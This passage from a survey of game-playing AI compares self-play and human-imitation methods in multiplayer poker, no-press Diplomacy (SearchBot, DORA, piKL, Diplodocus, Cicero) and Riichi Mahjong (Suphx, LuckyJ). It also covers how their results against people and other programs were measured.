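Hold'em is far too large for these measurements. MacQueen and Wright therefore only conjecture that self-play does well there because good players, whether professionals or programs, stay in a part of the game that is close to a set of stable pairwise contests.

This is plausible in hold'em because good players fold most of their hands early, so often only two remain when the first public cards appear. From then on the game is a two-player contest, although some of the money in the pot may have come from players who folded.

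Against two opponents who kept raising without looking at their cards, two of Abou Risk and Szafron's three-player programs lost more than they would have by always folding. These losses don't refute the conjecture, which is only about good players, and the programs' crude grouping of hands may have contributed to them. But the conjecture doesn't guarantee that CFR will do well against bad players, or against two players who are willing to lose money to hurt a third.

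Pluribus's results fit the conjecture but don't test it. The professionals were good players, and the rules forbade them to collude. In a direct test, programs trained separately by several groups, using different methods, would play at the same table. If one program did much worse against the others than against copies of itself, that would count against the conjecture. This test would not require calculating delta or gamma.

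### Later work

MacQueen's thesis extends the theory to games in which every player ranks her own strategies exactly as she would in a stable polymatrix game, even though the payoffs differ. Strategies from separate runs still form an equilibrium when combined in these games, but they no longer protect a player's payoff. Suppose Ann has to pay a fine whenever Bob plays left. The fine doesn't depend on what she does, so it gives her no reason to change her strategy, and the equilibria stay the same. But Bob can now lower her payoff by playing left.

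Sychrovský, MacQueen and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Games via Meta-Learning*, tested how much CFR's good results in Leduc depend on the rules. They changed the rules slightly so that the players' gains and losses no longer cancelled out, and standard regret-minimizing programs no longer reliably reached an equilibrium. Good results in small poker games may therefore depend on features that a minor rule change can remove.

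Sychrovský and colleagues then trained a neural network to predict the next round's regrets, choosing predictions that make the players' strategies less correlated. The method still leads to a coarse correlated equilibrium, and they proved that the less correlation remains, the closer the average strategies are to a Nash equilibrium. In the modified game, the method came closer to a Nash equilibrium than standard methods did. In ordinary three-player Leduc, it also gave the best approximation that they knew of at the time.

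Even within poker, CFR's good performance may not extend to slightly larger games. In the five-card Kuhn experiments in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, CFR got worse after a good start. If the game had split exactly into pairwise contests, the upper bound on CFR's distance from equilibrium would have kept shrinking as regret fell. MacQueen measured only the four-card game, so it isn't known whether delta is larger with five cards.

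## Diplomacy: self-play that learns a way of playing people do not share

Diplomacy is a board game set in Europe on the eve of the First World War. A player who gets no help from others has little chance of winning, whereas in poker helping another player is cheating. MacQueen and Wright suspect that self-play works in poker because good play there is close to a set of separate two-player contests. Diplomacy can't be divided this way because one player's attack often depends on another player's support, so it is a natural place to look for self-play to fail.

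Diplomacy players normally negotiate between turns. Most research uses **no-press** Diplomacy, which has the same rules but no messages, so a program's failures there can't be due to poor language skills.

### Why players need each other

Seven players each control one European power on a map of 75 provinces, 34 of which contain a **supply centre**. Each player starts with three or four centres and one army or fleet for each centre. Gaining centres lets a player build more units, and the first to control 18 centres wins.

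Many games end in a draw. Researchers usually score a draw by squaring each player's number of centres and dividing by the sum of the squares. If three players survive with 16, 12 and 6 centres, the squares are 256, 144 and 36, so they score 59%, 33% and 8%. The scores always add up to 100%, so the game is effectively zero-sum, and an equal share among the seven players is 14.3%.

Every turn, each player secretly writes an order for each of their units, and then everyone reveals their orders at once. A unit can stay put, move to a neighbouring province, carry an army across water or support another unit, including another player's. All units are equally strong, so a unit can only push another out if it has more support.

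Suppose Ann and Bob each have a unit next to a province that Cat holds with one unit. If one of them attacks and the other supports the attack, Cat's unit has to leave. If both attack, they block each other, and if each orders support for the other's attack, nobody moves. Ann and Bob face the same problem as the couple in the Battle of the Sexes, and without messages they can coordinate only through habit and each other's past moves.

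A player with many units can also have more than 10²⁰ combinations of orders to choose from in a single turn, because each unit has 26 valid orders on average.

### Searching among moves that people would make

The modern programs start from records of human games. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network called DipNet to imitate the play in more than 150,000 of these games, a method called **behaviour cloning**. DipNet beat the older programs, which followed hand-written rules.

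Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, added a search to this approach. They trained a similar network on 46,148 games from the website webDiplomacy, using only the moves of players with above-average ratings. It serves as a blueprint, and it also estimates each player's final score from any position. Their program, SearchBot, then works out each turn in four steps:

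1. It lists the moves that the blueprint considers most likely for each player, usually five for every unit the player has. A move here means a full set of orders.
2. It picks one listed move for each player, plays the game forward for two or three turns as if everyone followed the blueprint, and estimates the scores.
3. It repeats this hundreds or thousands of times, using regret matching to shift every player towards the moves that would have scored better.
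4. It plays its own part of the resulting approximate equilibrium.

SearchBot therefore never considers a move that people would be very unlikely to make. It also looks for an equilibrium only for the current turn and assumes everyone plays like a typical person afterwards.

SearchBot played 116 anonymous games against people on webDiplomacy and scored 26.6%, with a standard error of 3.2 points. It ranked 17th of the site's 901 no-press players. Most of its strength came from the search. One SearchBot against six copies of its own blueprint scored 52.7%, while one blueprint against six SearchBots scored 0.9%.

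Gray and colleagues also invited the top two finishers at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention to look for weaknesses in each program by playing against six copies of it. Over 35 games per program, the experts averaged 39.1% against DipNet, 22.5% against the blueprint and 5.7% against SearchBot. The researchers then trained a program to beat a fast imitation of SearchBot, and it scored at least 42% against six copies of that imitation. SearchBot itself is probably harder to exploit, but it may still have weaknesses that the experts didn't find.

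Separate searches could have found different equilibria, leaving Ann and Bob both ordering support. Gray and colleagues tested this by averaging two independently computed strategies for the same turn, and the average was about as close to equilibrium as either strategy alone. The blueprint is probably much of the reason, since both searches chose from the same short list of moves and assumed the same play afterwards.

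### DORA learns without human games

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) dropped human games from training in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*. Their program, DORA, starts from random play and learns only by playing against copies of itself.

DORA uses one network to propose moves and another to estimate the value of positions. On each turn of a training game, it computes an approximate equilibrium over the proposed moves, much as SearchBot does. It then adjusts the first network towards the moves the equilibrium uses and the second towards the scores the equilibrium gives.

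An agent can't learn a good move that its network never proposes. In one position from a real game, Austria had only two moves that would drive out a French army, and the chance of finding one at random was about one in a million. DORA therefore takes moves that already look good, changes the orders of a few neighbouring units, and adds any variant that beats the current equilibrium to its list of candidates.

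DORA's first test was a popular two-player version, France against Austria, on the same map. Bakhtin and colleagues invited top players of this version and offered them unlimited practice against DORA. The five who accepted ranked between 1st and 29th on webDiplomacy. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73% in 13 games as France, which is the harder side. Its average score was 78% after correcting for luck.

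DORA was better than the best people but far from an equilibrium. A program that the researchers trained to beat it won 90.5% of the time, or 85.8% when DORA also looked for extra moves during play. Against an exact equilibrium strategy, that program would have won no more than about half its games, averaged over the two sides. A superhuman program can therefore have large weaknesses even in a game where self-play can, in theory, find a safe strategy.

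### One among six

In the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues put a single copy of one program among six copies of another. They also trained a program, here called the human-started agent, whose networks first learned from human games. It went on to improve through self-play, but during training it only considered moves proposed by a network that imitates people. The scores are percentages, and an equal share is 14.3:

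| Lone player | Among six DipNets | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs | Among six human-started agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| SearchBot | 49.4 | | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| DORA | 22.8 | 11.0 | | 2.2 |
| Human-started agent | 45.6 | 36.3 | 3.2 | |

DORA and SearchBot each score less than an equal share, 14.3%, when playing against six copies of the other. A difference in strength alone can't explain this, because the stronger program would score more than 14.3% against six copies of the weaker one, as the human-started agent does against SearchBot. DORA and the human-started agent also both do badly against each other.

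The clearest evidence comes from a second DORA, trained the same way as the first but with different random numbers. One DORA scored 7.5% against six copies of the other, which scored 3.2% when the roles were reversed. But in three-player Leduc poker, separately trained players lost very little.

Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that self-play in Diplomacy reaches different equilibria in different runs, and that DORA's equilibrium differs radically from the way people play. They explain this by the support problem that Ann and Bob faced. Six copies of DORA have all learned which unit attacks and which supports, but a newcomer with other habits keeps giving orders that don't match theirs.

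The scores are strong evidence that the programs' ways of playing are incompatible, but weaker evidence that each one is an equilibrium, because nobody has calculated how much a player could gain by deviating from DORA's strategy in the seven-player game. The two-player version of DORA had large weaknesses, and the seven-player version used smaller networks to save computing time.

More self-play also made the human-started agent worse at playing with human-like programs. Among six SearchBots, it scored 36.3% after 50,000 training updates, 34.3% after 100,000, and 28.4% after 300,000. A version whose set of candidate moves could change during training scored lower, with 20.5% after 100,000 updates and 18.6% after 300,000. Self-play gradually moves an agent away from human play, even when it starts there.

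### Putting a price on unusual moves

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) measured how far self-play had drifted from human play by having programs predict people's orders. DORA predicted 29.1% correctly and the human-started agent 37.8%. In earlier tests on other games, networks that only imitated people predicted a little over 60% correctly.

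Their remedy, **piKL**, changes what each player in the search is trying to maximize. Let π be a player's strategy for the turn, τ the strategy of a network that imitates people, and u(π) the player's expected score given what the others do. The player maximizes

u(π) − λ × KL(π ‖ τ)

The second part is a penalty for playing differently from people. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(a)/τ(a)) over the moves a that the player makes. It is zero when π and τ are the same, and it grows when the player often makes moves that people rarely make. The weight λ determines how much expected score the player will give up to stay close to human play.

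If the others' strategies are fixed, the best choice is to play each move with probability proportional to τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the move's expected score. Suppose Ann has two moves, A and B. People choose A nine times in ten, but B would raise her expected score by 0.05.

| λ | How often Ann plays B |
|---|---|
| Very large | 10% |
| 0.1 | 15% |
| 0.01 | 94% |
| 0.001 | Almost always |

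At a λ of 0.01, Ann plays B nearly every time. If people played B only once in a thousand games, she would play it 13% of the time, with the same λ and the same gain. A very large λ gives pure imitation, and a λ of zero gives ordinary equilibrium search.

The search applies a penalty like this to every player, so the program also predicts that its opponents will prefer familiar moves. In the Ann and Bob example, if people in that position usually attack with Ann's unit, both players' penalties favour that attack.

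Jacob and colleagues proved that, for any number of players, the resulting strategy can't be further from human play than the largest possible score divided by λ. This limit is loose. If λ is 0.1 and scores are at most 1, the limit is 10, which still allows a player to always make a move that people make once in 22,000 times. The theorem connecting piKL to Nash equilibrium covers only two-player zero-sum games, so the case for using it in Diplomacy depends on experiments.

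With λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human moves as well as imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much in games against six imitators. With λ = 0.001, it predicted human moves better than ordinary search did and scored slightly higher. In games with players drawn at random from a pool of eight programs, piKL with this λ averaged 32.9%, the same search without a penalty 31.3%, and the imitation network 7.9%. Most of the strength here came from search. The penalty raised the score slightly, though it might have been expected to lower it.

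### Diplodocus and the tournament

The piKL program relied on position values learned from human games. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applies piKL's penalty during self-play. Its program, Diplodocus, trains much as DORA does, but uses a version of piKL to find each turn's equilibrium. The imitation network stays fixed throughout training, so the program's standard of human play doesn't change as it learns.

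Diplodocus assumes that players differ in how closely they follow human habits. In each round of a search, it draws a λ for each player at random from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. Simulated players with a high λ stay close to human habits, while those with a low λ mostly pursue their score. Diplodocus then chooses its own move with a λ of 0.0001, so it expects others to play like people but is barely constrained by human habits itself. On the first turn it uses larger values of λ, which makes its openings more varied and more like people's.

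A simpler approach is to calculate the best response to the imitation network, and Bakhtin and colleagues trained a program called BRBot to do that. But the imitation network blunders more often than people do, so a program trained this way can come to rely on mistakes that its real opponents won't make.

They tested two versions of Diplodocus, which had trained with different pairs of λ values, alongside BRBot and DORA in 200 games. Each game had one program and six people. The 62 human participants ranged from beginners to experts, and knew that one of the players was a program but not which. The researchers paid them by the hour, not by results, to discourage collusion. Among the 43 participants who played at least five games, the results were:

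| Player | Rank | Average score | Standard error | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% | 4 | 50 |
| Best-ranked human | 2 | 25% | 6 | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% | 4 | 50 |
| Human | 4 | 22% | 9 | 7 |
| Human | 5 | 22% | 3 | 57 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% | 4 | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% | 3 | 50 |

The ranking uses Elo ratings, which take into account the strength of the opponents and the power each player was assigned.

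Diplodocus clearly did better than DORA in the tournament, by 13 or 14 points, with a standard error of about 5 on the difference. The tournament results are not enough to show that it was better than BRBot or the best people, as the researchers point out. In a larger test against a mixture of other programs, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28%, BRBot scored 18% and DORA 13%, so Diplodocus probably is better than BRBot.

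DORA's result was close to an equal share, so a program trained without any human games was about an average player in this group. The same method beat the best people in the two-player game and dominates any table full of its own copies, but it gave DORA no advantage over ordinary opponents.

Three expert players also reviewed games by the four programs without knowing which was which. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with, but they disagreed about which version. One called Diplodocus-Low "very weak" and another called it "exceptional". They agreed about DORA, and one wrote that it seemed to misjudge what people were likely to do. Another wrote that it attacked too many players at once without considering that they would turn against it.

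### Cicero and the game with messages

Self-play is even less suited to the full game, because nothing in it pushes programs that invent their own way of communicating toward English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Cicero, which combines piKL with a language model trained on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 games.

Cicero predicts what each player will do with piKL, but the imitation network now takes the conversation into account as well as the board. If England promises to leave the Channel, the network gives that move a higher probability, though the search may still predict otherwise if breaking the promise would be much better for England. Cicero chooses its own orders in response to these predictions. For each message, it also selects a move that it wants the recipient to make and that the recipient might plausibly agree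 to. The language model writes a message that fits both Cicero's orders and the move it wants from the recipient, and filters discard messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or reveal too much to an enemy.

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league between August and October 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. The players weren't told they were playing against a program, and they had only five minutes to negotiate each turn, which left less time for its mistakes to show.

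Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested how much Cicero's messages contributed. They ran 180 games between copies of Cicero in which three of the seven players could communicate, and varied how those three did so. The best method gained them only 0.2 extra centres, which could easily be chance, whereas playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8.

They also ran 24 games in which two to four people, who knew that programs were present, played against copies of Cicero. Cicero won 20, but its copies held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if every player had been equally good. Still, people averaged fewer centres than Cicero with each of the seven powers.

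People were more persuasive than Cicero. They adopted 21.1% of the moves other people suggested to them, compared with 10.9% of the moves Cicero suggested. They also learned to recognize the program, and those who had played with it before did so more accurately. By their own account, they lied in 273 of roughly 5,150 messages to Cicero and in 45 of roughly 2,280 messages to each other.

### Language models without special training

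*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tests general-purpose language models at Diplomacy. The model being tested always plays France against the same opponents, with three rounds of negotiation per turn. Larger models scored higher on average, and the smallest, with 24 billion parameters, scored lowest. Between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid or otherwise wrong, which is a lot for a game where one misplaced support can ruin an attack.

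Negotiation seems to change which skills matter, judging by the two best models in the test, OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2. o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points of game score without messages but by only 0.65 with them, a lead that could have been chance. o3 stayed on good terms with the other players even when it had a large army. Each model played only 20 games in the main test, and newer models may do much better.

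*DipLLM* (2025) instead trains a language model specifically for the no-press game. The model played one power against six copies of each of several earlier programs, including Cicero, and averaged 23.0% with no program allowed to search. This is weak evidence of how well it would play against people, because all its opponents were programs and most of their strength had come from search.

*SPIN-Bench* (2025) also tests whether a language model has the more basic skill of conquering territory when the other powers never move. If a model fails this test, its results in full games would mostly measure its grasp of the rules rather than how it handles equilibrium selection.

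### Whether imitation solves the selection problem

A program can learn from human games which of the many possible sets of habits the other players follow, which the payoffs of Diplomacy don't determine. This is a practical solution for a program that has to play with people. Diplodocus only needs to know roughly which equilibrium people use and then play somewhat better than they do, without working out which equilibrium is best in principle.

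But this ties the program to the people it learned from. The human-started agent did very well among six SearchBots, which had also learned from people, but scored 3.2% among six DORAs. Bakhtin and colleagues don't report how Diplodocus does among six DORAs, but nothing in its method would help it there, and its penalty would keep pulling it towards human habits that the DORAs don't follow.

The tests against people can't reveal this limitation because the players came from much the same population as the training data. SearchBot, Diplodocus and Cicero all learned from games on webDiplomacy. SearchBot and Cicero then played on that site, and the Diplodocus tournament recruited its players there and from Diplomacy mailing lists. The larger Diplodocus test also included eight other programs, but they all relied on human games too. A more demanding test would use players from a community whose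 games were not in the training data, such as a club with its own ideas about which alliances are natural.

Imitation allows some variety. The range of λ values includes players who depart from common habits when doing so improves their results, and training on many people's games produces a mixture of styles, whereas six copies of DORA all play in one style. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applies the same approach to the cooperative card game Hanabi, using different values of λ to represent people of different skill. But in both games every simulated player stays tied to the same imitation network, so the program trains with stronger and weaker versions of familiar play but not with unfamiliar conventions.

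A person who found that a neighbour always expected to lead the attack would switch to supporting. Diplodocus can learn about a particular opponent only through what its networks infer from the board and the latest moves. As a result, Diplodocus-High kept proposing its favoured alliance after the other player had declined it, as one of the expert reviewers noticed.

The population can also change in response to the program. Gray and colleagues pointed out that people may start to copy a very strong program's style or look for ways to exploit it, which would make the old games a worse guide. In the tournament, Bakhtin and colleagues hid which player was the program, partly because people who know may gang up on it as an easy way to decide whom to attack. Wongkamjan and colleagues' players knew they faced programs, and they lied to Cicero more often than to each other. Cicero still won most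 of those games, but it had learned from people who believed they were writing to other people.

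## Four-player Mahjong: strength without an equilibrium target

The Diplomacy programs that did well against people computed an approximate equilibrium every turn, even though they had learned from human games. Suphx, a Mahjong program from Microsoft Research Asia, learned to imitate strong players and then improved by playing against copies of itself, without ever computing an equilibrium. It was the first program to outperform most top players at four-player Mahjong.

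### The rules and the ranking points

Riichi Mahjong, the Japanese form of the game, uses 136 tiles, four each of 34 kinds. Each player starts a round with 13 hidden tiles, then draws and discards one tile at a time. The first to complete a hand, normally four sets and a pair, wins the round. If she completes it with a tile she drew, all three opponents lose points to her. If she completes it with someone's discard, only that player loses points, so every discard carries a risk. Li, Koyamada and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Suphx* that more than 10⁴⁸ arrangements of the hidden tiles are possible at an average decision.

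A game on Tenhou, the most popular online platform for this form of Mahjong, lasts 8 to 12 rounds. Everyone starts with 25,000 points, but only the final order affects a player's rank, which goes up to 10 **dan**. In the site's expert room, first place earns 75 ranking points, second earns 30 and third earns nothing. Fourth place costs 105 points for a 5-dan player and 180 for a 10-dan player. (The figures for first and second come from the formula that Li and colleagues use to calculate results. Their table of ranking points lists 50 and 20, which doesn't fit it.)

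Suppose Ann has 45,000 points before the last round, Bob 30,000, Cat 13,000 and Eve 12,000. Ann discards a tile that gives Eve a small win worth 2,000 points. The game ends with Ann still first, Eve third and Cat fourth. Ann has given up 2,000 points to protect her lead, and Cat has lost 105 or more ranking points without making a mistake. Li and colleagues note that strong players who are well ahead do this on purpose.

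The payoffs also differ between players at the same table. The four results add up to 105 minus the last-place player's penalty, so they sum to zero only if that player is 5 dan. If a 10-dan player comes last, they sum to −75. A 10-dan player therefore has much more reason than the others to avoid fourth place, and may reasonably give up a chance of winning to do so.

### How Suphx learned

Li and colleagues judged that neither CFR nor the tree search used in Go would work directly. A regular game tree is hard to build because players can interrupt the order of play to claim a discard, and the tree would have a huge number of paths between one player's consecutive decisions.

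Suphx's training began with behaviour cloning, in which five neural networks learned from the games of top Tenhou players. One chooses discards, another decides when to declare **riichi** (announcing that the hand is one tile from complete, after which the player can't change it), and the other three decide when to claim tiles for sets. The discard network trained on 15 million decisions and matched the human choice 76.7% of the time. Suphx follows a simple rule for claiming wins: it always claims them unless it is the last round and winning would still leave it in last place.

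The networks also receive more than a hundred calculated features, such as whether discarding a certain tile could lead to a hand worth 12,000 points after three replacements. These calculations leave out what the opponents might do.

In the second stage, Suphx played against copies of itself, and training made the discards that led to better results more likely. Only the discard network learned from self-play. The researchers also steered the randomness of its choices towards a target, because with too little it soon stopped improving, and with too much the training became unstable.

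A single round's score is a poor guide to how well Suphx played it. Ann lost 2,000 points in her last round but secured first place. The final ranking is also a poor guide because it gives every round the same credit. The researchers therefore trained another network on top players' games to predict the final reward from the rounds so far, and they credited each round with the change in that prediction. If the prediction for Ann rose from 55 ranking points before the last round to 75 after it, she gets a credit of 20 despite losing points. In one example, the version trained this way was far ahead in the last round and discarded a safe tile, while the version trained on round scores took a risk to win the round.

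The hidden tiles made learning slow, so Li and colleagues first trained an "oracle" version that could see every tile. Having an ordinary program imitate the oracle didn't work well, because the oracle acts on information the ordinary program can't see. They hid the extra information from the oracle gradually, by lowering the probability that the network saw each piece of it from 1 to 0. They then continued training with much smaller adjustments and ignored some of the games that differed too much from the network's current play. Without these two changes, the continued training brought no improvement.

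The researchers tested each addition by having every version play a million games against three copies of a weak imitation network. Self-play improved on imitation, and adding the reward predictor and then oracle training improved the results further. These comparisons are precise, but they only measure how well each version beats one weak opponent.

The last technique adapts Suphx to the tiles it receives. At the start of a round, the program deals the remaining tiles at random 100,000 times, plays out each deal with four copies of itself and adjusts its strategy for that round. This assumes that the opponents play as Suphx does. Dealing at random is correct at this point because nobody has acted yet, whereas Pluribus has to infer its opponents' possible hands from their bets. In a test on hundreds of starting hands, the adapted version had a win rate of 66% against the original. The adaptation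 took too long for Tenhou's time limits, so Suphx's results there come from a version without it.

### Results on Tenhou

Suphx played 5,760 games in Tenhou's expert room, which is open to programs and to human players of 4 dan and above. It reached 10 dan, a higher rank than 99.99% of Tenhou's ranked players had ever achieved. It could not play in the stronger phoenix room, which admits only human players of 7 dan and above.

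A player's highest rank depends partly on luck, so Li and colleagues also report the **stable rank**, the rank at which a player with the same results would neither gain nor lose ranking points on average. The formula for the expert room is

stable rank = (5 × first places + 2 × second places) ÷ fourth places − 2

A player who finishes equally often in each place has a stable rank of 5. Li and colleagues compared Suphx with two earlier programs and with people who had reached 10 dan. TechNode's *Tencent's mahjong AI sets new gaming record on international mahjong platform* (2023) reports that a later program, Tencent's LuckyJ, did better still, and Riichi Notes' *How to Measure Mahjong Luck and Skill* (2024) gives LuckyJ's finishing places in the same room:

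| Player | Games | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakuuchi | 30,516 | 28.0% | 26.2% | 23.2% | 22.4% | 6.59 |
| NAGA | 9,649 | 25.6% | 27.2% | 25.9% | 21.1% | 6.64 |
| People who had reached 10 dan | 8,031 | 28.0% | 26.8% | 24.7% | 20.5% | 7.46 |
| Suphx | 5,760 | 29.3% | 27.5% | 24.4% | 18.7% | 8.74 |
| LuckyJ | 1,145 | 31.5% | 27.5% | 24.1% | 16.7% | 10.68 |

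Suphx's advantage over the top players comes mostly from avoiding last place. If it had come fourth as often as they did, with the same share of first and second places, its stable rank would have been about 7.8. It also discarded a tile that completed an opponent's hand in 10.1% of rounds, compared with 11.4% for NAGA and 12.2% for Bakuuchi.

Based on the finishing places, the standard error is about 0.4 dan for Suphx and 0.3 for the top players as a group, so the 1.3 dan gap between them is unlikely to be luck. The human figure is an average over the expert-room games of many top players who mostly played in the phoenix room, so the best of them could still be stronger than Suphx.

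LuckyJ's standard error is about 1 dan, because it played far fewer games. It was clearly better than the average for top players. It was probably better than Suphx too, but the gap between them is less than two standard errors. The announcement also came when LuckyJ reached 10 dan, and a player is more likely to reach a target after a lucky stretch, so 10.68 may be too high. (TechNode counts 1,321 games to reach that rank, probably because this includes games in lower rooms.)

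TechNode reports that LuckyJ also defeated six professionals at in-person events under the Chinese official rules. *Adapting Rules of Official International Mahjong for Online Players*, a January 2026 paper, calls Suphx the strongest program at Japanese Mahjong, but LuckyJ has the better record on Tenhou.

Self-play worked better in Mahjong than in seven-player Diplomacy, where DORA got only about an equal share when playing with people. Top players recognize that Suphx has its own style, favoring certain hands and keeping safe tiles for later, but it still beat them. Unfamiliar habits may hurt an agent less in Mahjong because players build their hands alone, whereas Diplomacy players need others to support their moves.

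This comparison is imperfect because DORA learned without human games, while Suphx relied on them throughout. Four of Suphx's five networks learned only by imitating human players, and its reward predictor also learned from human games. Less is known about Mahjong programs that learn from scratch. *Mahjax* (2026), a simulator that runs many games at once on graphics processors, should make such experiments faster.

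### Searching when too much is hidden

Poker programs improve their strategies by searching during play, and for two players there are safe ways to do this, meaning that the new strategy is no easier to exploit than the blueprint. The program ensures this by giving the opponent an imaginary choice at the start of the part it recomputes, either to play on or to take what he could have earned against the blueprint. If a new strategy offered him more than this with any hand, he would play on and profit, so the search avoids such strategies.

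The usual method has to consider every situation that the players' common knowledge doesn't rule out. Ann considers the hands Bob might have, then the hands Bob might think she has, and so on. This is manageable in hold'em, where a player has 1,326 possible hands, but not in Mahjong.

*Subgame solving without common knowledge* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2021) makes the search smaller by having Ann recompute her strategy only for situations close to what she knows. In the smallest version, she recomputes it only for the hand she holds and keeps the blueprint for her other possible hands.

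But she would have searched with those other hands too. Suppose Ann has five equally likely hands, two strong and three weak, and can either bet the size of the pot or give up. Her blueprint bets only the strong hands, so Bob folds to every bet, and she wins 0.4 pots on average. Her best strategy is to bluff with one of the three weak hands as well, which would earn 0.6. When she holds a weak hand and treats the rest of her strategy as fixed, the search correctly finds that she gains by always bluffing with it. But it finds the same for the other two weak hands, so she ends up bluffing with all three. Bob can then call every bet, which lowers her average to 0.2, below the blueprint's 0.4.

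*Opponent-Limited Online Search for Imperfect Information Games* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2023) proved that a modified version is safe. It requires the new strategy to do at least as well as the blueprint against every strategy the opponent might use. In the example, it would forbid each bluff, because a bluff loses money if Bob always calls. Ann would be safe but would gain nothing. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025), which presents a program for a chess variant with hidden pieces, also criticizes the safety requirement for removing much of the benefit of searching, especially if the blueprint is bad.

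**Opponent-limited search**, the second method Liu and colleagues introduced, restricts both how the opponent could have reached the current position and how he can play from there. The searching player can still change her own play, but the program no longer has to work out a free choice for the opponent with every hand he might hold, so the problem is much smaller. Pluribus uses a similar idea when it lets players choose among only four continuation strategies at the edge of its lookahead.

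The guarantee also becomes weaker. According to Liu and colleagues, the method keeps "some safety in the limit", but a real opponent can still use strategies that the search ruled out. Both of their methods were orders of magnitude faster than the usual search in medium-sized poker games. Opponent-limited search also significantly improved a program's play at two-player Mahjong, which is too big for the usual search.

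These results don't explain LuckyJ's success. TechNode's report gives the program's record but not its method, and Liu and colleagues tested their search with only two players. With three opponents, Ann can't protect herself by limiting what each could gain, because one may help another at her expense, as Ann helped Eve at Cat's expense.

A newer approach also covers only two players. In *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) improve a neural network's strategy during play and penalize it for moving away from the blueprint, much as piKL penalizes unusual moves in Diplomacy. They prove a limit on how exploitable the new strategy can become. If the largest payoff is 1 and the penalty's weight is 0.1, a blueprint with an exploitability of 0.0001 could end up at 0.063, and one that starts at 0.01 could end up at 0.64. The limit is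 therefore useful only for a very good blueprint, and it doesn't fully cover recomputing one part of a game. In practice, a program using this method won more than 80% of its Battleship games against one without it.

### What a ladder rank measures

A Tenhou rank measures a player's average result against opponents the site picks at random from the same room. It doesn't measure how close a strategy is to an equilibrium, and nobody has calculated how much one player could gain against three copies of Suphx or LuckyJ.

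Luck makes even the average hard to measure. Riichi Notes estimates that after 400 games, the 95% confidence interval for a stable rank extends about two dan either way. Ogami (2025), in *Efficient Performance Estimation for Mahjong Players*, cites Suphx's 5,760 games as an example of how many games a reliable test has traditionally needed. The highest rank a player has reached is a worse measure, because a player who keeps playing has more chances of a lucky run. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists Suphx, NAGA and LuckyJ as all having reached 10 dan, but according to Tencent's figures, NAGA needed 26,598 games and LuckyJ needed 1,321.

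A rank also depends on the payoffs. *Research on Mahjong AI Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a Japanese poster from the University of Tokyo, points out that existing programs are tuned for online play, where fourth place is heavily penalized, and not for professional rules. In its experiments, programs trained with online payoffs finished last less often, while those trained with professional payoffs finished first more often. Suphx's lead over top players depends heavily on avoiding last place, so it might be smaller under professional rules.

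The ladder doesn't test programs against people who have prepared to beat them. Suphx played 5,760 games, and most of its opponents probably had little chance to study it. DORA beat the best people at two-player Diplomacy, yet a specially trained program could still find large weaknesses in its play. Random seating also makes it hard for friends to play at the same table, where one could deliberately discard the tiles the other needs. And since Suphx couldn't enter the phoenix room, its opponents were often weaker than the people in the comparison group. Suphx and the top players both did well against the same sort of opponents, but that doesn't establish who would win if they all played at one table.

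Some developers instead test their programs against a fixed opponent. TanyaoDojo's *Mahjong AI checkpoints*, a small 2026 project, has each program play all four seats with the same tiles against three copies of Mortal, a strong open-source program. Over 100,000 games, its main program scored 4.66 placement points a game below Mortal's level, with a margin of error of about 0.5. This test is much more precise than a ladder rank and easy for others to repeat. But a program could score well by exploiting Mortal's mistakes, while a ladder tests it against many different players.

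## What can be guaranteed against opponents drawn from one population

Tenhou seats players at random from a large room, so over thousands of games a program like Suphx plays against the room as a whole more than against any particular three people. Ge and colleagues proved that random seating like this makes a guarantee possible. The guarantee is weaker than the one an equilibrium strategy gives in a two-player zero-sum game, and a player has to learn how the others play to get it.

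### An average player's result

The goal is to average at least an equal share, which is C/n when n players divide a fixed total C in a game that treats them all alike. Mahjong players start with 25,000 points each, so an equal share is 25,000 points. Subtracting the equal share from every score makes the goal an average of at least zero. Games in which some seats are better than others, such as poker, also treat players alike if the players take seats at random.

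In some multiplayer games, no strategy can guarantee even an equal share, which is what an average player gets.

### Opponents who differ and opponents who change

Suppose Ann, Bob and Cat play the reverse of the majority game. Each picks 0 or 1, and a player who is alone wins 1 while the other two lose 1/2 each. If Bob always picks 0 and Cat always picks 1, Ann always matches one of them and loses 1/2. This is true even if she knows what they will pick and they haven't planned it together. So no strategy guarantees an equal share in this game if the opponents can use different strategies from each other.

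Requiring the opponents to use the same strategy is not enough if they can change it freely between rounds. In the ordinary majority game, Bob and Cat can both keep picking the number that Ann is less likely to pick, so she loses at least 1/2 a round on average.

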